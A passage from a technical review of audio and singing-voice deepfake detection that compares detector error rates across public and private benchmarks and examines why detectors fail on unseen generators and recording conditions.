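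The leaderboard gives two summaries. The average EER is the mean of the 14 separate EERs, each at its own best threshold. The pooled EER combines all the clips and uses one threshold. A detector can have a perfect average EER but a very poor pooled EER if its scores shift between datasets. For example, every genuine clip might score 8 and every fake 6 in one dataset, while in another of the same size the scores are 4 and 2. Each dataset alone has an EER of 0%, but when they are combined, a threshold of 5 rejects half the genuine clips and accepts half the fakes, which gives a pooled EER of 50%. The pooled EER is closer to what a user would experience, though large datasets count for more in it.

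Dowerah and colleagues began with 12 detectors from researchers and three from companies. All but one of the 12 had trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table shows some of their EERs, with Teffic-Audio's later results for comparison:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | CodecFake | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 35.5% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| Nes2NetX | 0.1% | 22.1% | 7.8% | 39.3% | 31.5% |
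| XLSR+SLS | 0.2% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Whispeak (commercial) | 0.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Teffic-Audio (2026) | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The first column does not predict the others. XLSR+SLS had the lowest pooled EER of the 12 research detectors, 15.7%, while AASIST's was 33.2%.

Pooled scores from different dates may not be comparable. Whispeak's pooled score was 3.0% in Dowerah and colleagues' paper and 8.1% in the 2026 snapshot that Lin and colleagues used, although its average was the same in both.

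### Teffic-Audio

In July 2026 Lin and colleagues reported a pooled EER of 1.45% for Teffic-Audio, the lowest of any system on the 14 sets, with an average of 1.24%. A detector from the company Modulate had a slightly higher pooled EER, 1.59%, but a lower average, 1.10%. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026) still ranked the company's detector first on both measures on 19 August, so the official leaderboard had probably not listed Teffic-Audio by then.

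Lin and colleagues used a fairly ordinary detector and put most of their work into the training data. They combined 14 public deepfake datasets with five collections of genuine speech, for about 4.6 million fake clips and 2.5 million genuine ones. To balance the data, each training pass uses 1,000 fakes from each labelled generator and the same total number of genuine clips. About half of all clips then go through one or two random distortions.

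On ASVspoof 5, training with those distortions cut the same system's EER from 13.6% to 1.4%. The 1.4% is not a score on unfamiliar channels, because the codecs Lin and colleagues simulated include MP3, Opus, Speex and EnCodec, which are all in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation. Training on them is still sensible, since real phone calls and uploads use such codecs too.

The same caution applies to the fakes, because ten of the 14 test sets come from datasets whose official training parts are in Teffic-Audio's training mixture. Teffic-Audio has the lowest EER of any system on five sets, all among those ten. Lin and colleagues rightly point out that many of these datasets use different generators for testing than for training. Teffic-Audio's results on In-the-Wild and SONAR are better evidence, since neither dataset is in the mixture, and its EERs there are only 1.3% and 0.3%.

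The datasets also define fake speech differently. CodecFake labels speech fake if a neural codec has rebuilt it. ASVspoof 5 passes some genuine clips through EnCodec, a neural codec, and still labels them genuine. If the audio is similar enough, a detector can't classify every clip correctly under both rules. When Lin and colleagues added their distortions, the EER on CodecFake rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The conflicting labels may explain this small increase.

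### The Podonos benchmark

Anyone can download the Speech DF Arena datasets with their labels, so developers can keep adjusting a detector until it does well on them. In May 2026, Podonos, a company that sells voice AI evaluation, started a benchmark with private labels. According to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, vendors all advertise accuracy of around 99%, each on its own test set.

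The test has 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine. The genuine clips come from three public collections of read speech: VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS. About 25 TTS and voice-cloning systems made the fakes, including ElevenLabs and the downloadable models F5-TTS and Chatterbox, but Podonos does not publish the full list. Podonos throws out any fake that a speech recogniser can't transcribe correctly, then converts every clip to one of six file formats. Each detector labels the clips real or fake at its default threshold and is scored on accuracy, so guessing would score about 50%.

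*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces in full the latest table, which is dated 29 October 2026 and has 28 systems. Thirteen are more than 95% accurate, up from two in May. Two versions of ARCAS, made by the authors' own company, share first place with 99.93%, or three errors each. Of the 11 detectors with downloadable weights, nine score between 47.63% and 62.89%. The other two are AntiDeepfake, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, at 70.47%, and pellav2, from Pella Research, at 95.82%.

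A detector can have low accuracy because it separates fake clips from genuine ones poorly, or because its default threshold is wrong for this audio. AASIST wrongly flags 52.6% of the genuine clips and misses 51.1% of the fakes. These rates are nearly equal, so its EER must be about 52%, and changing the threshold would not make it very useful. AntiDeepfake flags only 0.4% of the genuine clips but misses 58.6% of the fakes, so its threshold may be far too lenient. It might separate the clips quite well at a different threshold, but Podonos does not report an EER that would show whether it does.

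Much of the published commentary comes from companies in the table. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the October winner. Ahmed (2026), who wrote *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, is chief executive of Resemble AI, which led the first three releases. In *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, on Aurigin AI's site, Sennhauser writes that the benchmark confirms Aurigin's detector leads in accuracy, but Aurigin has not come first in any of the five releases. Biometric Update's trade press article, *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark*, also repeats Aurigin's account of its own result.

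Podonos has business ties in the field too. Resemble AI has used Podonos's service to evaluate a version of its own speech generator, Chatterbox, and Resemble's detector is also tested on fakes from that generator. The table shows no sign of favouritism, and Resemble's best detector has since fallen to fourth.

Another weakness is that the audio is public, so keeping the labels private doesn't fully prevent cheating. Podonos used to run vendors' software itself, but for every commercial system added since it stopped, the vendor has downloaded the clips and sent back its answers. Because the genuine clips come from public collections, a dishonest vendor could look for matching recordings and work out most of the labels without a detector. Nothing published suggests that anyone has done this.

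### Why do the commercial systems score higher?

Two commercial detectors, Reality Defender and Hive, score lower than Pella Research's downloadable detector. Reality Defender scores 71.27%, because it flags more than half of the genuine speech as fake, and Hive scores 83.53%. Model size doesn't explain the differences in score. The smaller ARCAS, with 90 million parameters, ties with the larger one, while AntiDeepfake uses a version of XLS-R with two billion.

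The choice of detectors explains some of the gap. Several of the downloadable ones are checkpoints that individual users uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The strongest open system in Lin and colleagues' snapshot, DF Arena 1B, had an average EER of 5.9% on the 14 public sets, but it is not in the Podonos table. The "nine of 11" result therefore applies only to those 11 detectors, and the best open detectors might do considerably better.

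Old training data is the most obvious possible explanation. In its first post, Podonos blamed ASVspoof 2019 because its fakes predate ElevenLabs and the other popular cloning tools. A month later, it tested two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, which scored 56.83% and 47.63%. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* concluded that "newer training data alone does not close the gap". That conclusion is too strong, because although the ASVspoof 5 dataset is from 2024, the eight generators in its training part are versions of four designs published in 2020 or 2021. The two detectors were therefore trained on newer files, but not on fakes from the modern tools.

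Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the data and the model each contribute. The older designs that they retrained have much lower pooled EERs than similar detectors on the leaderboard:

| Model | Leaderboard version | With the Teffic-Audio recipe |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| WavLM Base | 33.5% | 9.4% |
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters | 16.1% | 6.1% |

Better training cuts AASIST's error by about half, as does switching to a detector with an XLS-R front end while keeping the old training data. Doing both reduces the error to 6.1%, which is still about four times the figure for w2v-BERT 2.0. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the front end, because the WavLM and XLS-R versions also have different back ends. But *DeepFense*, a toolkit that compares many combinations, found that the back end has a negligible effect, while the front end and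 the training dataset have a large one.

After retraining, AASIST's EER fell from 43.0% to 2.2% on In-the-Wild but rose from 0.8% to 16.2% on ASVspoof 2019, the benchmark it was originally trained for. The model is small and seems to have had too little capacity to do well on both. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) found that realistic training data improved accuracy more than a larger model did.

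These experiments used public test sets, so they can't show what drives the Podonos scores. To explain those scores, we would need to know how closely the test resembles the vendors' training data. ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox are such obvious tools to train on that a vendor would be negligent not to use them, and any vendor can download the collections that the genuine speech comes from. Training on the genuine speech can't be enough for a high score, because AASIST trained on VCTK speakers and still fails. But the test is much easier for a vendor that has trained on both the genuine collections and most of the 25 generators than for a detector that has trained on neither.

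Teffic-Audio shows that public data can produce a very good detector, so vendors don't necessarily need private recordings to do well. It is impossible to tell how much of their lead on Podonos comes from better models and how much from having trained on the same generators while vendors keep their training data private and Podonos doesn't break down scores by generator. Freezing the detectors and testing them on generators released afterwards would do much to separate the two.

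## Why do detectors miss speech from generators they have not seen?

Until 2022, researchers tested speech detectors almost entirely on ASVspoof data. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) tested the same kinds of detector on fakes that people had posted online. Their dataset, In-the-Wild, contains 37.9 hours of real and fake English speech in the voices of 58 politicians and celebrities. The fakes came from 219 recordings that their makers had advertised as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. For each speaker, they looked for genuine clips similar to the fakes in style, emotion and background noise.

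Of twelve detectors rebuilt and trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, RawGAT-ST did best on that benchmark, with an EER of 1.2%, but its EER on In-the-Wild was 37.2%. RawNet2 did best on In-the-Wild, with 33.9%, and one version of LCNN had an EER of 91.1% there. An EER above 50% means that a detector tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. Reversing the LCNN detector's answers would have cut its EER to 8.9%, so the cue it had learned still separated real speech from fake, but with the labels reversed.

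Müller and colleagues added the ASVspoof evaluation clips, which contain speech from 11 further generators, to the training data, but RawNet2's EER on In-the-Wild was still 33.1%. They suggest the extra clips added little because they too are based on VCTK.

The leading detectors now do well on In-the-Wild, where Teffic-Audio's EER is 1.3%. But in experiments with newer generators, detectors still perform much worse, and some of these experiments help explain why.

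### How far do the scores fall?

Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) built *XMAD-Bench*, a dataset of 668.8 hours of speech in seven languages. Half of the clips are fake. In each language, they trained six detectors on one collection of genuine speech and on fakes from two generation methods. The easier test used new speakers but the same collection and methods. The harder, "cross-domain" test used new speakers, a different collection and different methods.

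On the easier test, most of the detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the three in this table had EERs of 0.33% or less in every language. Their cross-domain EERs were much higher, though not everywhere:

| Language | ResNet-50 | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 68.5% | 25.8% | 37.7% |
| English | 45.5% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| German | 2.2% | 3.7% | 16.4% |
| Mandarin | 20.5% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
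| Romanian | 13.8% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
| Russian | 69.1% | 35.7% | 2.2% |
| Spanish | 4.1% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that reads spectrograms, did very well in German but was useless in Russian, so an average over the languages would hide how much its performance varied. Some of the accuracy figures also make detection look harder than it was. In Romanian, the Whisper detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.2%, but its accuracy was only 75.7% because its threshold no longer fitted the scores.

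Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TwinShift*, changed the speaker and the generator separately. They trained four detectors on fakes from the text-to-speech system F5-TTS, with all the genuine speech taken from a single collection. The average EERs were:

| Fakes made by | Speakers from training | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, as in training | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++, a new generator | 39.6% | 54.8% |

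The new generator hurt detection far more than the new speakers did. This experiment tests transfer between only two generators, in one direction, and none of the four detectors has a pretrained speech encoder. It probably overstates the drop in performance for a modern system.

Pretrained encoders don't guarantee that a detector will catch speech from unseen generators either. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight ready-made models on English and Spanish fakes from seven text-to-speech systems and three voice converters, most of them from 2025. The best model, a spectrogram model trained on ASVspoof 5, had an EER of 28.98%. Three did worse than chance, including two with wav2vec 2.0 encoders. On fakes from the voice converter Seed-VC, no model had an EER below 41%.

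The headline figure may partly reflect audio processing, because 46,000 of the 53,628 clips are copies of the fakes with added noise, compression or other changes. Sharma and Wang left the 3,028 genuine clips unprocessed, so a detector could identify a fake from the noise alone. Adding white noise to the fakes cut RawNet2's EER from 51.3% to 27.9%. On the 4,600 original fakes, the best EER was 26.7% and the others ranged from 39.9% to 54.4%, so the detectors failed even without the processing. The eight models do not include Teffic-Audio or the leading commercial systems, which might do much better.

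### Do newer fakes leave fewer traces?

One explanation is that generators have improved so much that there is less left to detect. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* provides the best evidence for it. The study pairs eight detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019, with one generator at a time. (Its abstract counts 17 generators, but the results cover 15.) Every test uses the same collection of genuine speech, so a difference in a detector's scores between two generators must come from the fakes. The table gives the lowest EER that any of the eight detectors reached:

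| Type of generator | Example | Lowest EER |
|---|---|---|
| Early GAN vocoder | MelGAN | 0.6% |
| Newer GAN vocoder | BigVGAN | 25.9% |
| Early diffusion vocoder | DiffWave | 1.0% |
| Newer diffusion vocoder | RFWave | 23.6% |
| Older text-to-speech | FastSpeech2 | 2.6% |
| Flow-matching text-to-speech | Matcha-TTS | 24.3% |
| Codec-based text-to-speech | MaskGCT | 24.9% |
| Codec-based text-to-speech | FireRedTTS-1S | 30.9% |

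The newer designs are clearly harder for these detectors. But they also differ more from the generators in ASVspoof 2019, so the table can't show whether they leave fainter traces or just different ones. Sound quality doesn't answer that question either. YourTTS had the best overall quality score of the six text-to-speech systems in the study, but one detector had an EER of only 5.5% on it.

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. Write $E(A \to B)$ for a detector's EER when it trains on dataset *A* and is tested on dataset *B*. If *O* is the old dataset and *N* the new one, then

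$$\underbrace{E(O \to N) - E(O \to O)}_{\text{performance gap}} = \underbrace{E(N \to N) - E(O \to O)}_{\text{hardness}} + \underbrace{E(O \to N) - E(N \to N)}_{\text{difference}}.$$

If the new fakes have few traces, even a detector trained on them will struggle, and the hardness term will be large. If they have plenty of unfamiliar traces, training on them will solve the problem, and nearly the whole gap will be difference. With ASVspoof 2019 as the old dataset and In-the-Wild as the new one, the results in percentage points were:

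| Detector | Gap | Hardness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 78.2 | −1.5 | 79.7 |
| RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |
| Whisper | 31.4 | −0.5 | 31.9 |

The method can detect hardness. When the researchers cut the ASVspoof clips to a quarter of a second, RawNet2's EER rose by 33.4 points, 30.4 of them due to hardness.

In-the-Wild predates today's generators, but Hong and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for newer ones. RawNet2 had an EER of 0.27% when trained and tested on fakes from MeloTTS, and 0.15% when trained and tested on fakes from OZSpeech, a newer voice-cloning system. When it was trained on MeloTTS and tested on OZSpeech, its EER was 75.0%. OZSpeech's fakes were no harder for it to detect than MeloTTS's, so hardness explains none of that increase. F5-TTS was harder than MeloTTS for all four detectors, but by about four points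 at most.

These calculations may still understate hardness, because Müller and colleagues split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing and don't mention keeping speakers or source videos separate. If the two sets share them, a detector could do well on new fakes partly by recognising where the clips came from. Even so, only a very large bias would make these numbers support the idea that the traces have mostly gone.

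### Do different generators leave different traces?

In the one-to-one comparison, the hardest fakes differed between detectors, so the misses can't be explained simply by some fakes having fewer traces. XLS-R with a Conformer back end had an EER of 2.3% on Grad-TTS and 26.7% on FastSpeech2. XLS-R with the SLS back end had an EER of 44.3% on Grad-TTS and 2.6% on FastSpeech2. Both detectors trained on the same data, and both generators use the same vocoder, HiFi-GAN. Each set of fakes had traces that one detector could recognise and the other mostly missed.

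In *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically. They generated 4,682 hours of fake speech by making a version of every genuine clip with each of 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders. In one experiment, they trained an XLS-R detector on fakes from a single generator and tested it on fakes from all the others, with genuine speech from the same collection in training and testing. When trained on any of five text-to-speech systems, the detector had an average EER of 10% to 18% on text-to-speech fakes but 44% to 50% on vocoder fakes, so the traces it had learned were almost no use for detecting them.

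Detectors also appear to need training examples of codec-based fakes. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of the Codecfake dataset, in which training on codec fakes gave an average EER 41.4% lower than training on vocoder fakes.

### Did the detectors learn the dataset?

A detector can learn traces of synthesis, but it can also learn how people recorded or prepared the files. The silence shortcut in ASVspoof 2019 is one known case, and several experiments suggest there are others.

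Wang and colleagues tested the detectors they had trained on one generator and crowdsourced speech on speech from the US Congress. The average EER on text-to-speech fakes rose from 10–18% to 45–67%. The detectors did badly even on fakes from the generator they had trained on. Changing the words but not the speech collection had made almost no difference.

Results on Hong and colleagues' main benchmark show a similar pattern, although they attribute the failures to new generators and speakers. The benchmark has six parts, each pairing one generator with its own set of genuine speech. In three parts, the fakes come from MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs, and the genuine clips come from ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, with different speakers in each part. Detectors trained on one of these three parts and tested on another had an average EER of about 4%, even though the generator and speakers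 were new. The same detectors averaged about 53% on the other three parts, whose genuine speech comes from other collections.

The source of the genuine speech may not fully explain this difference. MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs used built-in voices in this benchmark, while the other three generators cloned the voices of real speakers. The fakes from the first three generators may therefore have more in common with one another.

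Some detectors did much worse than chance. Those trained on the OZSpeech part had EERs of 94% to 97% on the MeloTTS part, and those trained on MeloTTS had EERs of 75% to 84% on OZSpeech. If the cue they learned in training had been missing, the EER would have been around 50%. The cue was probably present but reversed, as with LCNN on In-the-Wild. For instance, the genuine clips might be cleaner than the fakes in one part and noisier in the other. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

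XMAD-Bench provides a weaker hint of the same thing. Its cross-domain fakes in Russian and Romanian come from the same text-to-speech system, VITS, followed by the same voice converter, OpenVoice, yet ResNet-50 had an EER of 69.1% in Russian and 13.8% in Romanian. The genuine speech came from audiobooks in Russian and from the European Parliament in Romanian, though the training fakes also differed somewhat.

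The "difference" in Müller and colleagues' calculation combines the effects of unfamiliar synthesis traces and unfamiliar recordings, so it doesn't separate their contributions. The more controlled experiments suggest that both matter a good deal and that faded traces matter much less.

### Do larger models generalise better?

Müller and colleagues concluded that adding capacity to detectors would do little about unfamiliar fakes. Li, Chen and Wei (2024), in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, found that size does help if the model is pretrained. They fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper on WaveFake, a collection of vocoder fakes, and tested them on In-the-Wild:

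| Whisper model | Parameters | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 50.2% |
| Base | 74 million | 26.0% |
| Small | 244 million | 17.9% |
| Medium | 769 million | 14.3% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 11.5% |

The two results are compatible. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, too, the two detectors with pretrained encoders had the smallest gaps. A larger network that has learned from a lot of ordinary speech may rely less on quirks of the fakes it trains on.

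Size alone isn't enough, however. Li and colleagues also created SONAR, a test set of 2,274 fake clips from nine systems, including OpenAI's text-to-speech service and ByteDance's Seed-TTS. (One system generates environmental sounds, so 100 of the clips aren't speech.) Whisper Large had an average EER of 26.7% on SONAR, while HuBERT, which was trained on less than a tenth as much speech, had 12.1%. The best average, 10.1%, came from w2v-BERT 2.0, which was pretrained on 4.5 million hours of audio in more than 143 languages.

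Even w2v-BERT 2.0 had an EER of 39.8% on Seed-TTS. HuBERT had an EER of 11.0% on those fakes but 43.5% on OpenAI's, where w2v-BERT 2.0 had 21.7%. Teffic-Audio, which uses the same w2v-BERT 2.0 encoder but much more varied training data, later reached 0.3% on SONAR as a whole. The encoder could evidently detect these fakes, and the narrow fine-tuning data probably caused its earlier errors.

### Does more varied training data help?

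Training on AUDETER produced some of the largest measured gains. With noise and other distortions added during training, the error rate on In-the-Wild fell from 7.5% to 1.9% for an XLS-R detector with the SLS back end, and from 10.5% to 2.0% for one with an AASIST back end. For RawNet2, which has no pretrained encoder, it fell only from 37.8% to 27.1%.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the training data, this time without the added distortions. The EERs on In-the-Wild were:

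| Training data | XLS-R + AASIST | XLS-R + SLS |
|---|---|---|
| All generators, crowdsourced speech only | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Text-to-speech only, both speech collections | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Vocoders only, both speech collections | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Five of each kind, both speech collections | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| All generators, both speech collections | 5.1% | 4.2% |

Cutting the number of generators roughly in half did little harm, as long as both kinds remained. Removing the Congress speech raised the EER several times over, which is more evidence that detectors need varied genuine speech as well as varied fakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because removing the Congress collection also removes about half of the recordings, and Wang and colleagues found that the amount of data matters too. They also report the best EER for each setting, so all of these figures are probably a little too low.

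Ciobanu and colleagues similarly found that wav2vec 2.0 trained on five other languages had a cross-domain EER of 11.8% on English and Mandarin, compared with 28.8% and 25.4% for detectors trained on English and Mandarin themselves. But some of the improvement may come from familiar generators, because XTTSv2, which made some of the Mandarin test fakes, had also made training fakes in German, Russian and Spanish.

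Training on more generators can also make a detector worse. The SLS version that did well on In-the-Wild saw its error rate rise from 7.5% to 22.8% on DFADD, a set of fakes from five other systems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to generators with unusually strong fingerprints. If one generator is very easy to recognise, the detector can lower its training loss by learning that generator's quirks instead of cues that would work on others.

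To find such generators, they froze a trained detector and added a small classifier that tried to name the system behind each fake. It recognised SparkTTS and BigVGAN most reliably. They then trained a new detector in two stages, leaving out those two at first. In the second stage they brought them back, but used the first-stage model as a "teacher" that the new one had to keep agreeing with on everything else. The loss for a clip *x* was

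$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x) + \lambda(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\right).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda(x)$ is zero for clips from SparkTTS and BigVGAN. For the detector with the AASIST back end, this repaired the damage:

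| Version | In-the-Wild | DFADD | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 10.5% | 11.9% | 46.1% |
| AUDETER, all generators at once | 2.0% | 27.7% | 13.8% |
| AUDETER, two stages | 2.3% | 6.3% | 12.8% |

The method cost very little on In-the-Wild, but an EER of 12.8% on SONAR is still too high for most uses.

Another approach is to train on harder fakes instead of more of them. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to reconstruct audio into hard training examples, on the theory that a detector that can handle these will also handle easier fakes. They report a lower average EER than their baseline, but their system also changes the training objective and how it combines the encoder's layers. Hong and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the general theory. OZSpeech was the hardest target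 for most of their detectors, but training on it gave the worst results on other generators. Difficult fakes may help only when the genuine and fake clips match closely in everything except the synthesis.

### Can a detector adapt to a new generator?

A call centre has plenty of recordings of its own calls but usually doesn't know which are fake. Domain adaptation tries to fit a detector to its new setting using such unlabelled recordings. Ciobanu and colleagues name it as the next step for XMAD-Bench but did not try it. The score corrections that Zhou and Wang tested are a simple form of domain adaptation, but moving a threshold can't help a detector that scores the new fakes as more genuine than real speech.

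Fine-tuning on a few labelled fakes can help more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two of their detectors on ten clips from OpenAI's service. Accuracy on OpenAI's fakes rose from 78% to about 97% for w2v-BERT 2.0 and from 57% to about 85% for HuBERT. They set the threshold at the EER point each time, so the gain must have come from better separation of real and fake clips, not from the choice of threshold.

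When updated on more than ten examples, both models began to do worse on WaveFake, their original training data. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Updating on Seed-TTS fakes brought smaller gains and larger losses elsewhere. An operator therefore has to retest the detector on older generators after every update, or an attacker could use one of them to evade it.

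Wang and colleagues' teacher model might limit the forgetting, since it is meant to preserve what a detector has already learned as new generators are added. However, they used it to add two generators in a single round. A detector in service would need many rounds, and each could begin only after someone had obtained samples from the new generator.

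## How well are fake singing voices detected in clean recordings?

Singing detectors also have to detect fakes from generators that weren't in their training data, and developers have much less data to train them on than they do for speech. Singers hold notes, slide between them and cover a wider range of pitch than speakers do, so a detector trained only on speech may mistake genuine singing for a fake. Most released songs also include instruments, but researchers can avoid this complication by testing detectors on unaccompanied vocals. On those, the best detectors do well against most of the generators in the main benchmark.

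### From FSD to CtrSVDD

In *FSD*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset of 200 real and 450 fake Chinese songs. For 350 of the fakes, they split a real song into vocals and instruments, ran the vocals through a popular voice converter (RVC or one of three versions of So-VITS-SVC) and mixed the converted vocals with the instruments. They generated the other 100 with DiffSinger, using phonetic transcripts of the lyrics that a professional annotator had corrected by ear. They tested detectors on the full songs and on vocals extracted with separation software.

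Three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs below 3% on that benchmark, but their average EERs on the full songs were 46% to 47%, which is close to guessing. Extracting the vocals didn't help, and AASIST's average EER rose slightly, from 45.7% to 47.9%. This may be because the separation software leaves its own artefacts in both real and fake vocals.

Training on songs greatly reduced errors. AASIST's average EER fell to 13.3% on full songs, and a detector with an XLS-R front end reached 9.5% on extracted vocals. But some of this improvement may come from recognising the singers. In the So-VITS-SVC part of the data, two people sing all the real songs, and all the fakes imitate two other voices. These voices are the same in training and testing, so a detector could sort many of those clips by voice alone.

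The RVC fakes are a fairer test because the detectors weren't trained on their generator, singers or target voices. On extracted vocals, both the XLS-R detector and AASIST had an EER of about 7% on the So-VITS-SVC fakes. On the RVC fakes, the EER rose to 13.9% for XLS-R and 31.3% for AASIST.

The CtrSVDD dataset, from 2024, is much larger, with 47.64 hours of genuine singing and 260.34 hours of fakes in Mandarin and Japanese. Its makers started from collections of unaccompanied vocals, so they needed no separation software. They cut the recordings into clips and made fakes with seven singing synthesisers and seven singing voice converters, which they numbered A01 to A14. Zhang and colleagues give the split:

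| | Training | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | A01–A08 | A01–A08 | A09–A14 |
| Fakes | 72,235 | 37,078 | 79,173 |
| Genuine clips | 12,169 | 6,547 | 13,596 |
| Singers | 59 | 55 | 48 |

This is the ASVspoof 2019 layout, and it has the same weakness, which is that the development fakes come from the same generators as the training fakes. In the challenge plan, Zhang and colleagues report that the EER of their two baseline detectors quickly fell below 1% on the development set and came close to zero, but stayed above 10% for both on the evaluation set.

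The evaluation set is also narrower than the full dataset. Its genuine recordings come from M4Singer, KiSing and a release by the makers of ACE Studio, a commercial singing synthesiser. All three are Mandarin collections, so we can learn little from the test about detecting fake singing in Japanese. In *Which Layer to Trust?*, Hurt and Yang (2026) point out that the 53,983 fakes from A09 to A13 come from only 11 singers. When they allowed for this by resampling the singers, several differences between versions of their detector were no longer clear.

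### Which fakes are hard to detect?

*CtrSVDD* gives scores for two baseline detectors. The one that works on the raw waveform did better, with an overall EER of 13.75%, compared with 16.15% for the one that uses LFCCs. The overall figures hide very large differences between generators:

| Generator | Type | Design | Raw waveform | LFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | Conversion | So-VITS-SVC with a different vocoder | 6.72% | 5.35% |
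| A10 | Conversion | So-VITS-SVC with MR-HuBERT | 0.96% | 2.92% |
| A11 | Conversion | So-VITS-SVC with WavLabLM | 3.59% | 5.84% |
| A12 | Synthesis | DiffSinger | 26.83% | 29.47% |
| A13 | Conversion | So-VITS-SVC with Chinese HuBERT | 0.95% | 3.65% |
| A14 | Synthesis | ACE Studio ("ACESinger") | 19.03% | 24.00% |
| All six | | | 13.75% | 16.15% |

The baselines made very few errors on A10 and A13, but both generators closely resemble two in the training data, A07 and A08. These four and A11 are all versions of So-VITS-SVC, which uses a pretrained speech model to extract the words from the source singing, then passes the result to a network based on VITS that produces the waveform in the target voice. A07 and A08 use WavLM and ContentVec as the speech model, while A10, A11 and A13 use others. The part that generates the sound has the same design in all five, so a detector that has learned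 its traces from A07 and A08 should also recognize them in the other three.

Some of the converted voices are also poor imitations. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) used a speaker recognition network to identify the singers that the CtrSVDD fakes imitate. The network made many errors on A07 to A10 and on A13, which the study links to the poor quality of the cloned voices. A poor imitation doesn't necessarily contain stronger traces of synthesis, so this may not be why detectors catch these fakes. But some of the easiest fakes to detect in the benchmark would be of little use to an impersonator.

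DiffSinger, by contrast, uses a simple network to predict a rough spectrogram from the score and lyrics, a diffusion model to refine it, and a vocoder to turn it into sound. The diffusion model starts from a partly noisy version of the rough spectrogram instead of pure noise. One of the training generators, A04, also uses diffusion, so the technique was not completely new to the detectors. It is still unclear why A12 is so much harder to detect than the conversions.

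### The SVDD 2024 challenge

The organisers ran a public challenge on this dataset in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, 47 teams submitted scores, and 37 beat both baselines. The official ranking left out the ACE Studio fakes and the genuine clips that go with them. On the remaining clips, the raw-waveform baseline had an EER of 11.16%, and the winning team, Fosafer Speech, had an EER of 1.65%.

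These were the top four:

| Team | Official EER | A09 | A10 | A11 | A12 | A13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosafer Speech | 1.65% | 0.23% | 0.06% | 0.37% | 4.19% | 0.07% |
| NBU_MISL | 2.00% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.94% | 5.17% | 0.10% |
| I2R-ASTAR | 2.22% | 0.65% | 0.51% | 2.49% | 4.57% | 0.64% |
| Qishan | 2.32% | 1.02% | 0.69% | 2.54% | 4.42% | 0.76% |

At least three-quarters of the fakes that the winner accepted came from DiffSinger. At the threshold for its official EER, the winner accepted 1.65% of 53,983 fakes, or about 890. Its EER on each of the four converters was at most 0.37%. The official threshold is stricter than the thresholds for those EERs, so the winner accepted at most 0.37% of the converters' fakes, or about 200 clips in total.

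A high overall rank did not guarantee good results on every collection. NBU_MISL came second, with an EER of 2.07% on M4Singer but 8.98% on KiSing. The team Star came eighth but had the best EER on KiSing, 1.79%.

The top four used similar methods. They built their detectors on self-supervised speech models and combined the scores of two to five subsystems:

- **Fosafer Speech** combined three subsystems. It trained on ten further collections of speech and singing and on extra data it had generated, and it used adversarial training in one subsystem to help it adapt to new recordings.
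- **NBU_MISL** had one subsystem for low frequencies and one for high frequencies, both with features from Chinese HuBERT. It added recordings that it had passed through the vocoder HiFi-GAN.
- **I2R-ASTAR** combined five subsystems that differed in how they merged the speech model's layers and in the type of RawBoost distortion in training.
- **Qishan** ran two speech models with the SLS back end and kept whichever score was further from zero. It used no extra data and no augmentation, yet finished only 0.67 points behind the winner.

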